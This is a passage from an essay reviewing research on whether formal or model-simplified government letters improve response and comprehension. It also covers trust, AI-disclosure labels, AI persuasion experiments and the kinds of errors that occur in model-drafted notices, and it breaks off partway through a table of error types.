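In *The Formality Effect*, Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption, held by many people who write for governments, that a letter should be friendly and colourful. They ran three field trials and three online studies, with a total sample of 67,632. They define a formal letter as one with a standard typeface, black print, no pictures apart from a logo, and impersonal language that may have a higher reading level. In each field trial, a public body sent each address either a formal or an informal letter, chosen at random.

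| Request | How the letters differed | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a local, minority-owned or woman-owned business (10,000 businesses) | Look and language; informal letter half as long | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Join an ambulance membership scheme (35,172 households) | Mainly look; informal letter one paragraph shorter | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Visit a web page about California's own earned income tax credit (20,000 households) | Look only | 2.8% | 3.6% |

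The formal letter worked better in every trial. The relative increases were 25%, 45% and 28%, but the 45% increase, in the ambulance trial, amounted to only eight more households per thousand. Before seeing the results, 351 academics and practitioners guessed which letter in each pair had worked better. For each pair, at least 84% chose the informal one. An official who asks a model to make a letter friendlier is following the same intuition that informal letters work better.

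Formality may not fully explain the results of the first two trials. The formal letter to businesses also gave more background on why the city wanted the information. The informal ambulance flyer was the one the city normally sent, so residents may have paid more attention to the formal letter because it was new. The tax-credit trial isolates formality best, because both versions had exactly the same words, but it measured only visits to a web page. Formal design brought about 80 more visits per 10,000 letters. The trial belonged to a wider series of experiments in which no letter had a meaningful effect on how many people claimed the credit, and there is no sign that formal design brought anyone more money.

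To find out why formal letters do better, the researchers showed one of the six letters to each of 1,189 people online. Of those who saw an informal letter, 52% thought the government had sent it, and the share was 21 points higher among those who saw a formal one. Readers of the formal letters also found them more credible and important, were less inclined to suspect a scam, and said they were more likely to act. In another online study, 584 people imagined a letter from the government, a charity or a company. They expected the government's letter to be the most formal, and thought it more important to do what the government asked. Linos and colleagues conclude that people use formality as a shortcut for judging whether a letter is genuine and important. The shortcut is not very safe, because fraudsters can also copy a logo and black print.

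All of these studies took place in the United States, where trust in government is low, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The field trials also involved only voluntary requests. None of this research shows that a formal tax demand makes more people pay.

Arispe Tejada and Marino Fages (2025), in *A Comment on "The formality effect"*, reproduced the main findings computationally. This checks the analysis but doesn't show that new letters in another city would have the same effect. They also divided the sample by age, education and gender, and the main results generally held. Men were less likely than women to see the formal letters as formal, yet formality increased men's likelihood of acting by more than women's. This counts slightly against the idea that people act because they notice the formality, though a difference between subgroups can easily arise by chance.

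### Why a higher response does not show understanding

Several of the research teams also tested comprehension online, with different people from those who received the letters. These comprehension results can be compared with the letters' effects on behaviour.

| Change | Effect on action | Effect on tested comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Court date at the top of the summons | Missed dates down 6.2 points | Correct court date up from 19% to 38% |
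| Denser tax-credit notice | Claims down 6.1 points | Correct answers down 18 points |
| $3,043 in the tax-credit headline | Claims up 13 points (families) | Correct answers down 7 points (not significant) |
| Formal instead of informal letter | Action up 0.8 to 1.9 points | Correct answers up from 93.7% to 95.2% (not significant) |

Action and understanding moved together with the summons and the denser notice, but with the headline amount and the formal letters, action rose without any clear change in understanding. The evidence on the headline is fairly imprecise. In the same survey, people who saw the $3,043 headline expected about 2.7 times as much money as people who saw the plain notice. The figure was a true maximum, but it seems to have misled people about what they were likely to get. Average payments in the trial were $1,531 for families with children and $247 for everyone else.

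The comprehension test for the formal letters was also very easy. *Supplemental Materials for The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) describes a single multiple-choice question about what the letter was asking the reader to do, with wrong options such as registering to vote or paying a parking ticket. A reader can get this right from the heading alone. The result therefore shows that formal design did not hide the letter's purpose, but not whether readers knew who qualified, what the ambulance scheme covered or what would happen if they did nothing. The test for the summons was harder, and 62% of people who had just seen the improved form still could not pick out the court date, although in real life they would have had the form to look at again.

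Whether people respond to a letter is a reasonable sign of whether they understood it when there is one right thing to do and they need the information to do it. The summons is such a case, because nobody can attend court without knowing when and where. Attending is also usually in the recipient's interest, since about two thirds of those who turn up have their case dismissed. A letter about an overpaid benefit is different, because some recipients should pay, some should ask for instalments and some should appeal.

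A trial that counts only the response the agency wants could favor a letter that omits information recipients need. In an invented example, an agency writes to 1,000 people about overpayments, and 200 of them have good grounds for an appeal. After the original letter, 500 people pay and 120 appeal. A model then redrafts the letter, putting the amount in the headline and dropping the paragraph about appeals. Now 600 people pay and 20 appeal. Measured by payments, the new letter is better by ten percentage points, partly because the appeals paragraph is missing.

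One reply is that formal does not mean complex, so a letter can look official and still be easy to understand. Linos makes this point herself in GovTech's *Government Communications*. She does not want the paper read as an argument for complexity, and she thinks plain wording and a formal layout go well together. The evidence supports her. In an online experiment with 688 people, a formal layout made a letter seem more formal even though its language stayed informal, and the tax-credit mailings of 2010 show how much harm complexity can do.

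If a change of layout can increase responses while every word stays the same, a higher response rate is a less reliable sign that the text is good or that readers understood it. In the business trial, the formal letter got more registrations even though it was about twice as long and harder to read. A machine-drafted notice normally goes out on the agency's own template, so a draft with the wrong deadline gets the same logo, typeface and signature as a correct one. If the wording is also plain, readers may trust it even more, because people tend to believe text that is easy to read (the easiness effect).

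## Trials of model-written plain language: do readers understand more?

Since 2023, several research teams have tested how well people understand text that a language model has simplified or summarised. Most of the texts were passages from science, encyclopaedias or court rulings, so the results apply only indirectly to official notices. One small Dutch trial used letters from local government.

### Model versions against expert originals

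The largest trial comes from Google, which was testing its own model. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built a simplifier from Gemini 1.5 Flash that was meant to lose as little content as possible. A second Gemini model scored how easy each new version was to read. A third broke the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version, and gave penalty points for anything missing, added or distorted, such as 2 for a missing claim and 4 for a false addition. Another model then revised the simplifier's instructions, and the cycle ran 824 times.

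The researchers recruited 4,563 adults to read short passages in one of six subjects, and excluded people with a background in that subject. They assigned each person at random to the original passages, the simplified ones or both. Only some people could look back at the text while answering. Each of the 31 passages came with two multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had written from the original without seeing the simplified version.

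Among people who could look back at the text, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of questions correctly and readers of the simplified versions 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for legal texts. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. If everyone guessed when they did not know an answer, readers of the originals knew about 30% of the answers and readers of the simplified versions about 35%. People who could not look back scored up to 9 points lower on either version, but gained about as much from simplification. The participants were paid and may have hurried, which would have lowered all the scores.

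The legal texts were not much like notices. Three were Wikipedia paragraphs on legal doctrines, one was a clause from a sample rental agreement, and one was part of a California property disclosure form. There were only ten legal questions, and at least one was poor. It asked why a pool might be unsafe, and the answer marked correct was that the barrier might close automatically, which appears in neither version of the text.

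A passage from the US tax authority, which the researchers classed as finance, was closer to official text. It listed the people who cannot take the standard deduction, a fixed sum that most taxpayers may subtract from their income. One group is nonresident aliens, which the simplified version explained as "someone not a US citizen living in the US". Most readers would take that to mean any foreigner who lives in the country, but US tax law treats many of them, including green card holders, as residents, who can usually take the deduction. Neither question about the passage covered this point, so the error could not lower anyone's score.

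### Model versions against human plain language

For *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a plain summary written by a person. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of every abstract, one for each of six sets of instructions. Four sets stressed a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one combined all four, and one stressed nothing in particular.

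The readers were 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results, rated the summary, and wrote down what they remembered of it.

Readers rated the GPT-4 and human summaries much the same. The only significant difference in ratings was that the informativeness version did worse on necessary background. All six GPT-4 versions scored as easier to read on three readability formulas, but people who read the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. How much people remembered did not differ reliably. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to write simply received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

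Only 459 of the 1,346 complete sets of responses remained after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or worked unusually fast or slowly, but the comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346. Careless answers usually obscure a real difference, so they are unlikely to have created this one, but they make its size uncertain. Guo and colleagues could not tell which feature of the human summaries helped. Background information may have helped, because readers who thought a summary gave enough of it also tended to answer more questions correctly.

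### Why the two studies differ

| | Guidroz and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison text | Expert original | Plain summary written by a person |
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 |
| Instructions | Refined over 824 automated rounds | Short description of each aim |
| Length | One paragraph, meant to keep all the content | Summary, longer than the human one |
| Questions | Two per passage, by the researchers | Three per abstract, by the model Llama 3, checked by people |
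| Readers | 4,563, screened for subject knowledge | 150, with many careless responses |

The results probably differ mostly because the studies compared the model's text with different things. GPT-4 could easily write something clearer than a biomedical abstract and still do worse than a person who set out to explain the same research to the public. The Google result is therefore more relevant to an agency that would otherwise send its old letter, while the result from Guo and colleagues is more relevant to one with a good plain-language editor.

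An earlier experiment fits this explanation. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2023) asked 120 people to read summaries of US Supreme Court rulings, some written by GPT-4 and others by legal professionals for the website Justia. About 80% of people who read a GPT-4 summary could say which way the court had ruled, compared with about 72% for Justia. The professionals' summaries were at university reading level, while the GPT-4 versions suited readers aged 13 to 15. The test was easy, because the question had only two possible answers.

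The prompt in that experiment also asked GPT-4 to persuade the reader to agree with the court's conclusion. The researchers wanted the summaries to present the court's reasoning faithfully, without adding counterarguments. Used to draft a letter refusing a benefit, the same instruction could discourage people from appealing when they should.

The other differences are harder to weigh. GPT-4 might have done better with instructions as carefully refined as Google's. The wording of the questions matters too. If Llama 3 wrote them from the human summaries, for example, those summaries had an unfair advantage. Separating these explanations would require a trial that compared the original, a model's version and a good editor's version using the same readers and questions.

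### Automatic measures of quality

Developers usually score machine-written text with software instead of testing readers. Guo and colleagues checked whether ten such measures predicted how many questions people answered correctly, using the stricter set of 459 responses. Only one did so to a statistically significant degree. It is called QAEval, and it works in three steps:

1. Software generates questions and answers from a trusted reference text, in this case the human summary.
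2. A question-answering model tries to answer the questions using only the new text.
3. The program scores how closely these answers match the reference answers in meaning.

Common alternatives, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mainly count the words and phrases that two texts share. Suppose the reference sentence is "You must appeal within thirty days". The wrong version "You must appeal within ninety days" keeps five of its six words. The correct version "You have thirty days to appeal" keeps only four, so a simple word count scores the wrong version higher. QAEval could generate a question about how long the reader has to appeal, and would mark "ninety days" as wrong.

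Even QAEval predicted comprehension only weakly. When its score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, comprehension rose by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Two measures of how well the sentences fit together narrowly missed significance, so QAEval's advantage over the other measures is not clear-cut. QAEval's questions also come only from the reference text, so it can detect that a new letter omits the right to appeal but may miss a false statement that the model has added, like the explanation of "nonresident alien".

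Developers can also ask a model to evaluate the text. Alves, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative AI approach for creating and validating simplified versions of government documents*, used GPT and Gemini to simplify 14 preliminary decisions of a Brazilian audit court. The models then scored the simplified texts on 18 questions about plain language, and people checked the scores. The models tended to overestimate how readable and understandable the texts were, and all of them often left out critical information. No members of the public took a comprehension test.

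### Government letters

The trial closest to official notices is *Clearer Governmental Communication* (Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman, 2024), in which ChatGPT 3.5 rewrote six of the hardest letters in a collection of 200 from Dutch public bodies. Early attempts left out important information. The best method was to have ChatGPT turn each letter into bullet points and then write an easy text from them. A legal expert judged that the final versions kept the important legal content.

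In February and March 2023, 72 people each read three letters about social care, some in the original wording and some rewritten. The first explained what help was available, the second gave the rules for a personal care budget, and the third announced a decision on an application for one. A linguist and a legal expert had written questions about what the letters meant and what the reader should do next. With the rewritten letters, scores on meaning rose from roughly 70% to over 90%, and scores on what to do next rose by 19%.

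These gains are much larger than Google's, but the test conditions were favourable. Participants could take notes and answered questions after each paragraph. They played a carer whose aunt wanted a stairlift, so their own care was not at stake. The researchers had corrected any contact details that differed from the original and restored the layout, so participants never saw the unchecked output that a hurried official might send. Older people did worse on the questions about what to do, which is a concern because many recipients of such letters are old.

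The automatic measures were badly wrong here. A Dutch readability tool rated four of the six ChatGPT letters as harder than the originals. It gave its best scores to the versions by an older language model, RoBERTa, placing all six in the easiest category. The experts found that RoBERTa had simplified the letters so much that their meaning was lost. In one case it had replaced *besluit* (decision) with *antwoord* (response). Under Dutch administrative law, people can formally object to a *besluit*, so this change could keep readers from realizing that they have something to challenge.

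### Felt and tested comprehension

In the Google trial, people also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Simplification raised confidence significantly in most subjects, including law, but the gains in accuracy were often small. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that greater confidence is not a good sign of greater comprehension.

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with court documents. The researchers gave 16 people in China two long criminal judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in a reading tool that used AI to add a summary, a timeline and links to the relevant passages. With the tool, people's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. Their scores on questions about the judgment, which covered time limits and next steps, rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10. The difference in scores was not statistically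 significant, but with so few people the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. The researchers had checked the tool's account of both cases by hand, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI gets a deadline wrong.

In a survey experiment reported in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), people drafted comments to the government on a proposed policy, with or without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education but did not improve their understanding of the policy.

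In the Mechanical Turk study, readers who rated a summary as faithful or clear were somewhat more likely to answer the questions correctly, but the average ratings did not show that the human summaries worked better. In *Improving Doctor-Patient Communication Using Large Language Models*, 63 young adults read fictional medical notes, and GPT-4's lay versions improved both how well they felt they understood the notes and how well they did when tested. An agency that only asks people whether its new letters are clearer cannot tell whether good ratings mean that people understand more.

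Some researchers still rely only on readers' preferences. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, asked science and engineering readers to compare summaries of computing papers with simplified versions. Readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements, but they did not take a comprehension test.

### Old models and readers with nothing to lose

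These trials used models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The Google team used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Dutch team ChatGPT 3.5, and Im and Färber GPT-4o mini. The Mechanical Turk, court-opinion and medical-note studies used GPT-4. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes in simplifying a letter, but none of these trials shows how much more its readers would understand. Once a letter is clear, further improvements to its wording may also help less, because people still skim and forget.

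Neither of the two large 2025 studies tested whether a reader could find a deadline, recognise a duty or choose between paying and appealing. The Dutch and Chinese trials came closer by including questions about next steps, but both were small. Participants faced no consequences for mistakes, as in the experiments with contracts and jury instructions.

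## Experiments on confidence, trust and tone

In the trials of model-written text, simpler wording often raised readers' confidence by more than their accuracy. Psychologists had noticed something similar before language models were in general use. People who find a text easy to follow tend to believe it more and to rely more on their own judgement of it, which is known as the easiness effect. Almost all the evidence for it comes from texts about science, so applying it to official notices takes some care.

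### The easiness effect

Scharrer and colleagues' *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes their 2012 experiment, in which non-experts read short texts arguing for causal claims about medical issues. The claims were fictitious, so readers could have no prior opinion about them. Some texts were full of technical terms, and others used familiar words instead. The science was equally complicated in both versions, and laypeople had no sound basis for judging either. Even so, readers of the easy texts agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgments and felt less need to ask an expert.

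*When science becomes too easy* (2017), by the same group, used real articles. Laypeople agreed more with articles written for the general public than with articles written for experts, and were more confident in their judgements of them. Using real articles makes it more believable that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. But popular and expert articles may differ in much more than vocabulary, so the 2012 texts are a better test of wording.

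In the 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues analysed answers from 43 students who were already firmly convinced that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Each student read four short texts, supposedly to help a friend with an essay. Two texts supported a claim that fitted the student's view and two supported a claim that contradicted it, and in each pair one text was easy and the other difficult. Easy wording helped only the claims that fitted the student's view. The researchers suggest that a contradiction, like a difficult text, reminds readers that they are not experts. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a weaker effect on unwelcome claims.

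Researchers have two main explanations for the easiness effect. A reader may take a simple account as a sign that the subject itself is simple. Or the text may be so easy to read that its content feels familiar, and people tend to believe familiar statements. Neither mechanism requires the reader to be careless, which may be why warnings have had limited success. When Scharrer's group told readers that a claim was controversial, or that the topic was very complex, the effect weakened but did not disappear. It appeared even when the source was obviously not credible.

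*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) tested whether a video about the bias could protect people from it. Psychologists at the University of Cologne showed 179 people animated summaries of four studies, in either plain or scientific language, and some of them watched the video first. People who saw the plain summaries found them easier to understand, thought the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. The video about the bias made no difference to these ratings. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so the experiment might have missed a small benefit.

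A much larger experiment, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), casts doubt on part of the effect. It gave 1,467 laypeople four short research summaries each, varying how easy the text was and how scientific its style was. Easiness did not affect how trustworthy readers found the text or its author, but a more scientific style made both seem more trustworthy. In an earlier study led by Kerwer, however, readers found plain summaries more credible than the original abstracts, so it is unclear whether easy wording makes a text more believable. The evidence that it makes people rely more on their own judgement is more consistent, and the 2023 result does not bear on it.

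The advantage of a scientific style resembles the formality effect, in which formal-looking government letters seemed more credible. A notice can combine plain wording with an official style, so readers may trust it because of the style, whether or not the plain wording adds to their trust.

### Carrying the findings over to notices

A science text contains general claims, whereas a notice mixes general rules with facts about the reader's own life. Suppose a letter says, "Your savings of $9,000 are above the $8,000 limit, so your payments will stop." The recipient can check the savings figure against a bank statement, and may know it better than the agency does. The limit comes from a rule that most recipients have never seen, so they are in much the same position as a layperson reading about medicine. If the easiness effect carries over to notices, it should make people more willing to accept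 a wrong limit, but have much less effect on whether they accept a wrong figure for their own savings.

The 2021 result also suggests that easy wording could do most to make confident errors believable when the news is welcome, as in a letter that wrongly tells people they need not renew a claim. Someone who is sure that they qualify for a benefit and receives a refusal already has a reason to doubt the letter, while a person who reads "You do not need to do anything" may be relieved and look no further. Nobody has tested this with notices, and the students in the experiment had nothing to gain from either answer.

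An experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael, described in the 2021 article, used descriptions of policies, which are closer to government decisions than climate science is. Simple language made people rate a policy more favourably if it matched their politics and less favourably if it did not. A plainly worded refusal might therefore provoke more objections than an obscure one. But simple language may just have made it easier to see which side a policy was on.

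For notices, the most worrying part of the effect is that readers are less inclined to ask an expert. A benefits adviser or a lawyer can recognise a wrong deadline at once, but only if the recipient brings them the letter. People who believe they have understood a letter may be less likely to seek help than people who struggle with it. A clearer letter may therefore get less outside checking, so an error in it could survive longer. This is still a poor reason to write difficult letters, because the dense tax-credit notices described earlier cost many people money they could have claimed.

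### Trust in government text that a model has reworded

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, come closest to testing trust in machine-drafted notices. They took 20 exchanges from a Chinese website where people write to local leaders and receive official replies, and used GPT-4o to make the replies clearer, more polite and more empathetic. Each of 220 citizens read six exchanges, three with the original reply and three with a reworded one. The citizens did not know that a model had changed any of the replies.

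The citizens rated each reply on five-point scales. Rewording raised politeness by 0.34 points and trust in government by 0.27, but clarity by only 0.10, which was barely statistically significant. Clarity therefore probably explains little of the gain in trust, and the warmer tone is a more likely cause. Nobody tested whether the citizens understood the replies. Almost three quarters of the citizens were 35 or younger, none was over 65, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

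The prompt may have changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. It included an instruction to provide reassurance where appropriate, by outlining the steps being taken or setting clear expectations. If an official's reply mentioned no steps, the model could only leave them out or make them up. A reply promising an inspection that nobody has planned might score very well on trust. Readers' ratings cannot rule this out, so each reworded reply would need to be compared with its original.

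Zhang and Nie also had the model soften messages from citizens. The 214 civil servants who rated the messages found the softened versions clearer, more respectful and easier to answer. They also rated them as slightly less urgent and needing slightly less empathy in the reply, but these differences were not statistically significant. For complaints, the rating of how much empathy was needed dropped from 3.50 to 3.24. A change of tone may thus affect how seriously the reader takes a problem, though the evidence is weak.

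*When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) describes an online experiment with 307 participants on how actual and perceived authorship affect how convincing people find a government foresight report and how willing they are to read it. Separating the two is useful because an agency can change the author without changing who readers believe wrote the text. But foresight reports discuss possible futures and make no decisions about the reader. People can safely ignore them, so their willingness to read one is a poor guide to how they would treat a tax demand.

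*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. About 71% trusted what chatbots say about public services at least somewhat, and 69% did so for legal matters. Only 24% and 19%, respectively, trusted them "very much". People trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more. Each person was asked about only two of six topics, so each figure rests on roughly 670 people.

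The respondents came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos study cited by Enock and Margetts. Regular users had more than three times the odds of trusting chatbots, so the panel probably overstates the country's trust. The survey also asked about information people get from a chatbot, whereas a machine-drafted notice carries the agency's name, and most recipients will judge it as they judge the agency. The figures may be more relevant to recipients who ask a chatbot whether the letter is right.

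*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which people who weren't told the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. Their willingness is a sign of trust, but it doesn't show that the model's advice was better.

### The dilemma of disclosure

An agency that drafts letters with a model must decide whether to tell recipients, unless the law requires it to, as California's does. Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested both choices on 1,500 American adults in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. Each person saw four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as hearing loss and strep throat.

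Some people saw posts with no label, and others saw posts labelled as edited by AI, generated by AI, or made without AI. A final group saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. The posts were actually the CDC's own and, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI, so the differences between the groups come from what people believed about the posts.

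On a seven-point scale, an up-front AI label lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points, the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 and its perceived expertise by 0.19. These changes were small, and the posts remained highly credible. When people discovered the use of AI late, the CDC's trustworthiness fell half a point further than it did with an up-front label. Denying the use of AI had no clear advantage over saying nothing.

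People who saw an AI label also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but this seems to be the fall in the odds of a correct answer, not in the share of correct answers. On average, people answered 6.32 of 8 questions correctly, or 79%. Cutting the odds by 17% lowers that to about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question. That hardly matters for a health post, but in a letter with an appeal deadline, even a small loss of attention could harm the reader.

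This gives agencies an awkward choice. Labelling AI use makes every letter somewhat less credible and may make readers less attentive, but leaving out the label does harm only if someone finds out. In the experiment, people who saw unlabelled posts did not suspect AI, but those posts were human work, so the result does not show that readers would fail to recognise a model's writing. The late-discovery group learned of the AI use and its concealment in the same message, and may have reacted mostly to the concealment. Someone who receives a wrong notice would probably discover both along with the mistake, which could damage credibility even more.

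*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recognition. Participants with a background in machine learning read abstracts of research papers in that field. Humans had written some of the abstracts, a model had edited others from the human versions, and the model had written the rest from the full paper. The group that had to guess identified the right category in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. If specialists could not recognise its writing, recipients of a short official letter are unlikely to do better with a stronger model.

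In this study, disclosure did not reduce trust. People who knew how each abstract was written tended to rate the human and edited versions as more trustworthy than people who had to guess did. The two groups gave almost the same ratings to abstracts written entirely by a model. The groups were small, and having to guess may have made people suspicious of everything they read. Experts who use these models themselves may also mind them less than the public does.

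Labels naming AI or a human as the author seem to have little effect on whether people accept an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far readers moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Other experiments did find some effects. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people in one experiment thought identical arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use its advice.

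The wording of a label may matter, but a short label doesn't explain much. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI". They cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people tend to read an AI label as a sign that the text was fully automated. The loss of trust disappeared when researchers explained that AI had only helped to draft the text or make it clearer. An agency could put such an explanation in a letter, but it would take up space near the top, where readers need the decision and the deadline.

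### General warnings and particular errors

A label identifies who or what wrote a text, while a warning tells people that the text may be wrong. The most common warning is some version of "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared it with fuller explanations of the risks in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the standard sentence. The other four read a series of cards about what can go wrong, some covering general risks and others health risks, and some groups also learned why the errors occur. Everyone then saw the same five conversations between a user and a health chatbot.

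People who had read the cards trusted the chatbots less than people who had seen only the standard sentence, with an average of 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the standard sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explaining the causes of errors made no clear difference either. People who knew more about AI did gain some confidence from the warnings, so warnings may help these people most, even though they need them least.

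Every group received a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the standard sentence is better than no warning. Nor did anyone have to find a mistake. Lower trust is useful if it makes people check the right things, but it can also make them doubt a correct letter, which for a notice may mean a missed payment. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that messages that use fear work better when they also tell people how to respond. A warning such as "Check that the income shown below matches your payslips" would give recipients something to act on, unlike "AI may have helped to write this letter".

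Even a specific warning cannot replace a correct draft, because recipients can check a notice against their own payslips but usually not against the law. Someone who has never seen the rule on appeals will not spot a wrong deadline, however suspicious they are.

Research on persuasion provides some of the clearest evidence that readers miss false statements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) fact-checked what AI and human persuaders told people in conversations about politics, then compared the results with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

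### What persuasion experiments imply for a single letter

The same experiments show how much a model can change people's minds in conversation. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared with paid research. In a separate test, AI models and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

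A letter is unlikely to have the same power. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half for 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. A letter is a single message, and its recipient cannot ask it questions. Adding more claims to a letter may not help, since extra information reduced responses in the tax-credit trial.

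Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A false statement about the law in a letter may therefore persuade readers as much as a true one. This is an inference from conversations about politics, but it is consistent with the field trials, in which people acted on letters whose content they could not always report correctly.

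The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again, usually about ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is not very reassuring for official letters, because paying once or missing one appeal deadline is enough to make the effect permanent.

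Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested people under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. In a smaller test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view.

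| What people experienced | Subject | Change in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chats | Basic income | 0.034 |
| Paid task: discuss the subject with a slanted chatbot | Social media | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Basic income | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no question about basic income, the eight weeks moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single conversation moved it by 21. An important reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up during the eight weeks. Even after the researchers changed the website to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income.

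The small effect of covert persuasion therefore does not show that a slanted letter is harmless. A letter about an overpayment always raises that subject, and the recipient has a strong reason to read it, so in this respect it is closer to the social media task than to the eight weeks of ordinary chats. But people in that task had a conversation and researchers measured their opinions, whereas a letter may ask for money, state a penalty and come from an agency with power over the recipient. The numbers in the table do not predict how many more people would pay, or fail to appeal, if a model made a letter more persuasive.

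### Instructions, prompts and hidden rights

Agencies have good reasons to want people to act on their letters, so the tone of a notice cannot be completely neutral. But it is difficult to tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. Suppose an agency has decided that someone must repay $480 by 4 May, and the law gives that person until the same day to appeal.

A clear instruction would be "You must repay $480 by 4 May unless you appeal by that date." The firm tone is appropriate because the duty is real, and the sentence includes the exception.

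A legitimate prompt would be "Put 4 May in your calendar now, so that you have time to pay or appeal." It makes people more likely to act in time without adding a duty or removing an option, and it helps those who want to appeal as much as those who want to pay.

If a notice says "Please pay $480 by 4 May to settle this quickly" but leaves out the right to appeal, or mentions it only on a later page, many readers will conclude that they have to pay. This can happen even when every word is true and the tone is friendlier than in the instruction.

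A useful test of a notice is whether its wording works by changing what people do or by changing what they believe they are allowed to do. The New York summons trial's text messages about arrest pass, because the risk of arrest was real. "Act immediately" fails if the law allows thirty days, because it makes people believe they have no time to get advice. The tax-credit headline stating the maximum payment is a harder case, because the true figure helped people claim but also inflated their expectations.

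A soothing tone can also mislead. "There is no need to worry while we look into this" may lead a recipient to wait while the time for an appeal runs out. "We would be grateful for your reply by 4 May" makes a legal deadline sound like a request. A model instructed to be warm and reassuring, as GPT-4o was in the Chinese study, may write sentences like these even if no official intends to mislead. A model asked to "make this more persuasive" may instead play down the paragraph on appeals, because it gives readers a reason not to pay.

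## Measured errors in model rewriting, translation and answers

A misleading tone is only one way a draft can go wrong. Seven kinds of error matter most because each can change what recipients do or which rights they lose. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Source text | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | You can appeal in writing. | You can appeal in writing or by phone. |
| Dropped condition or exception | Repay $480 by 4 May unless you appeal. | Repay $480 by 4 May. |
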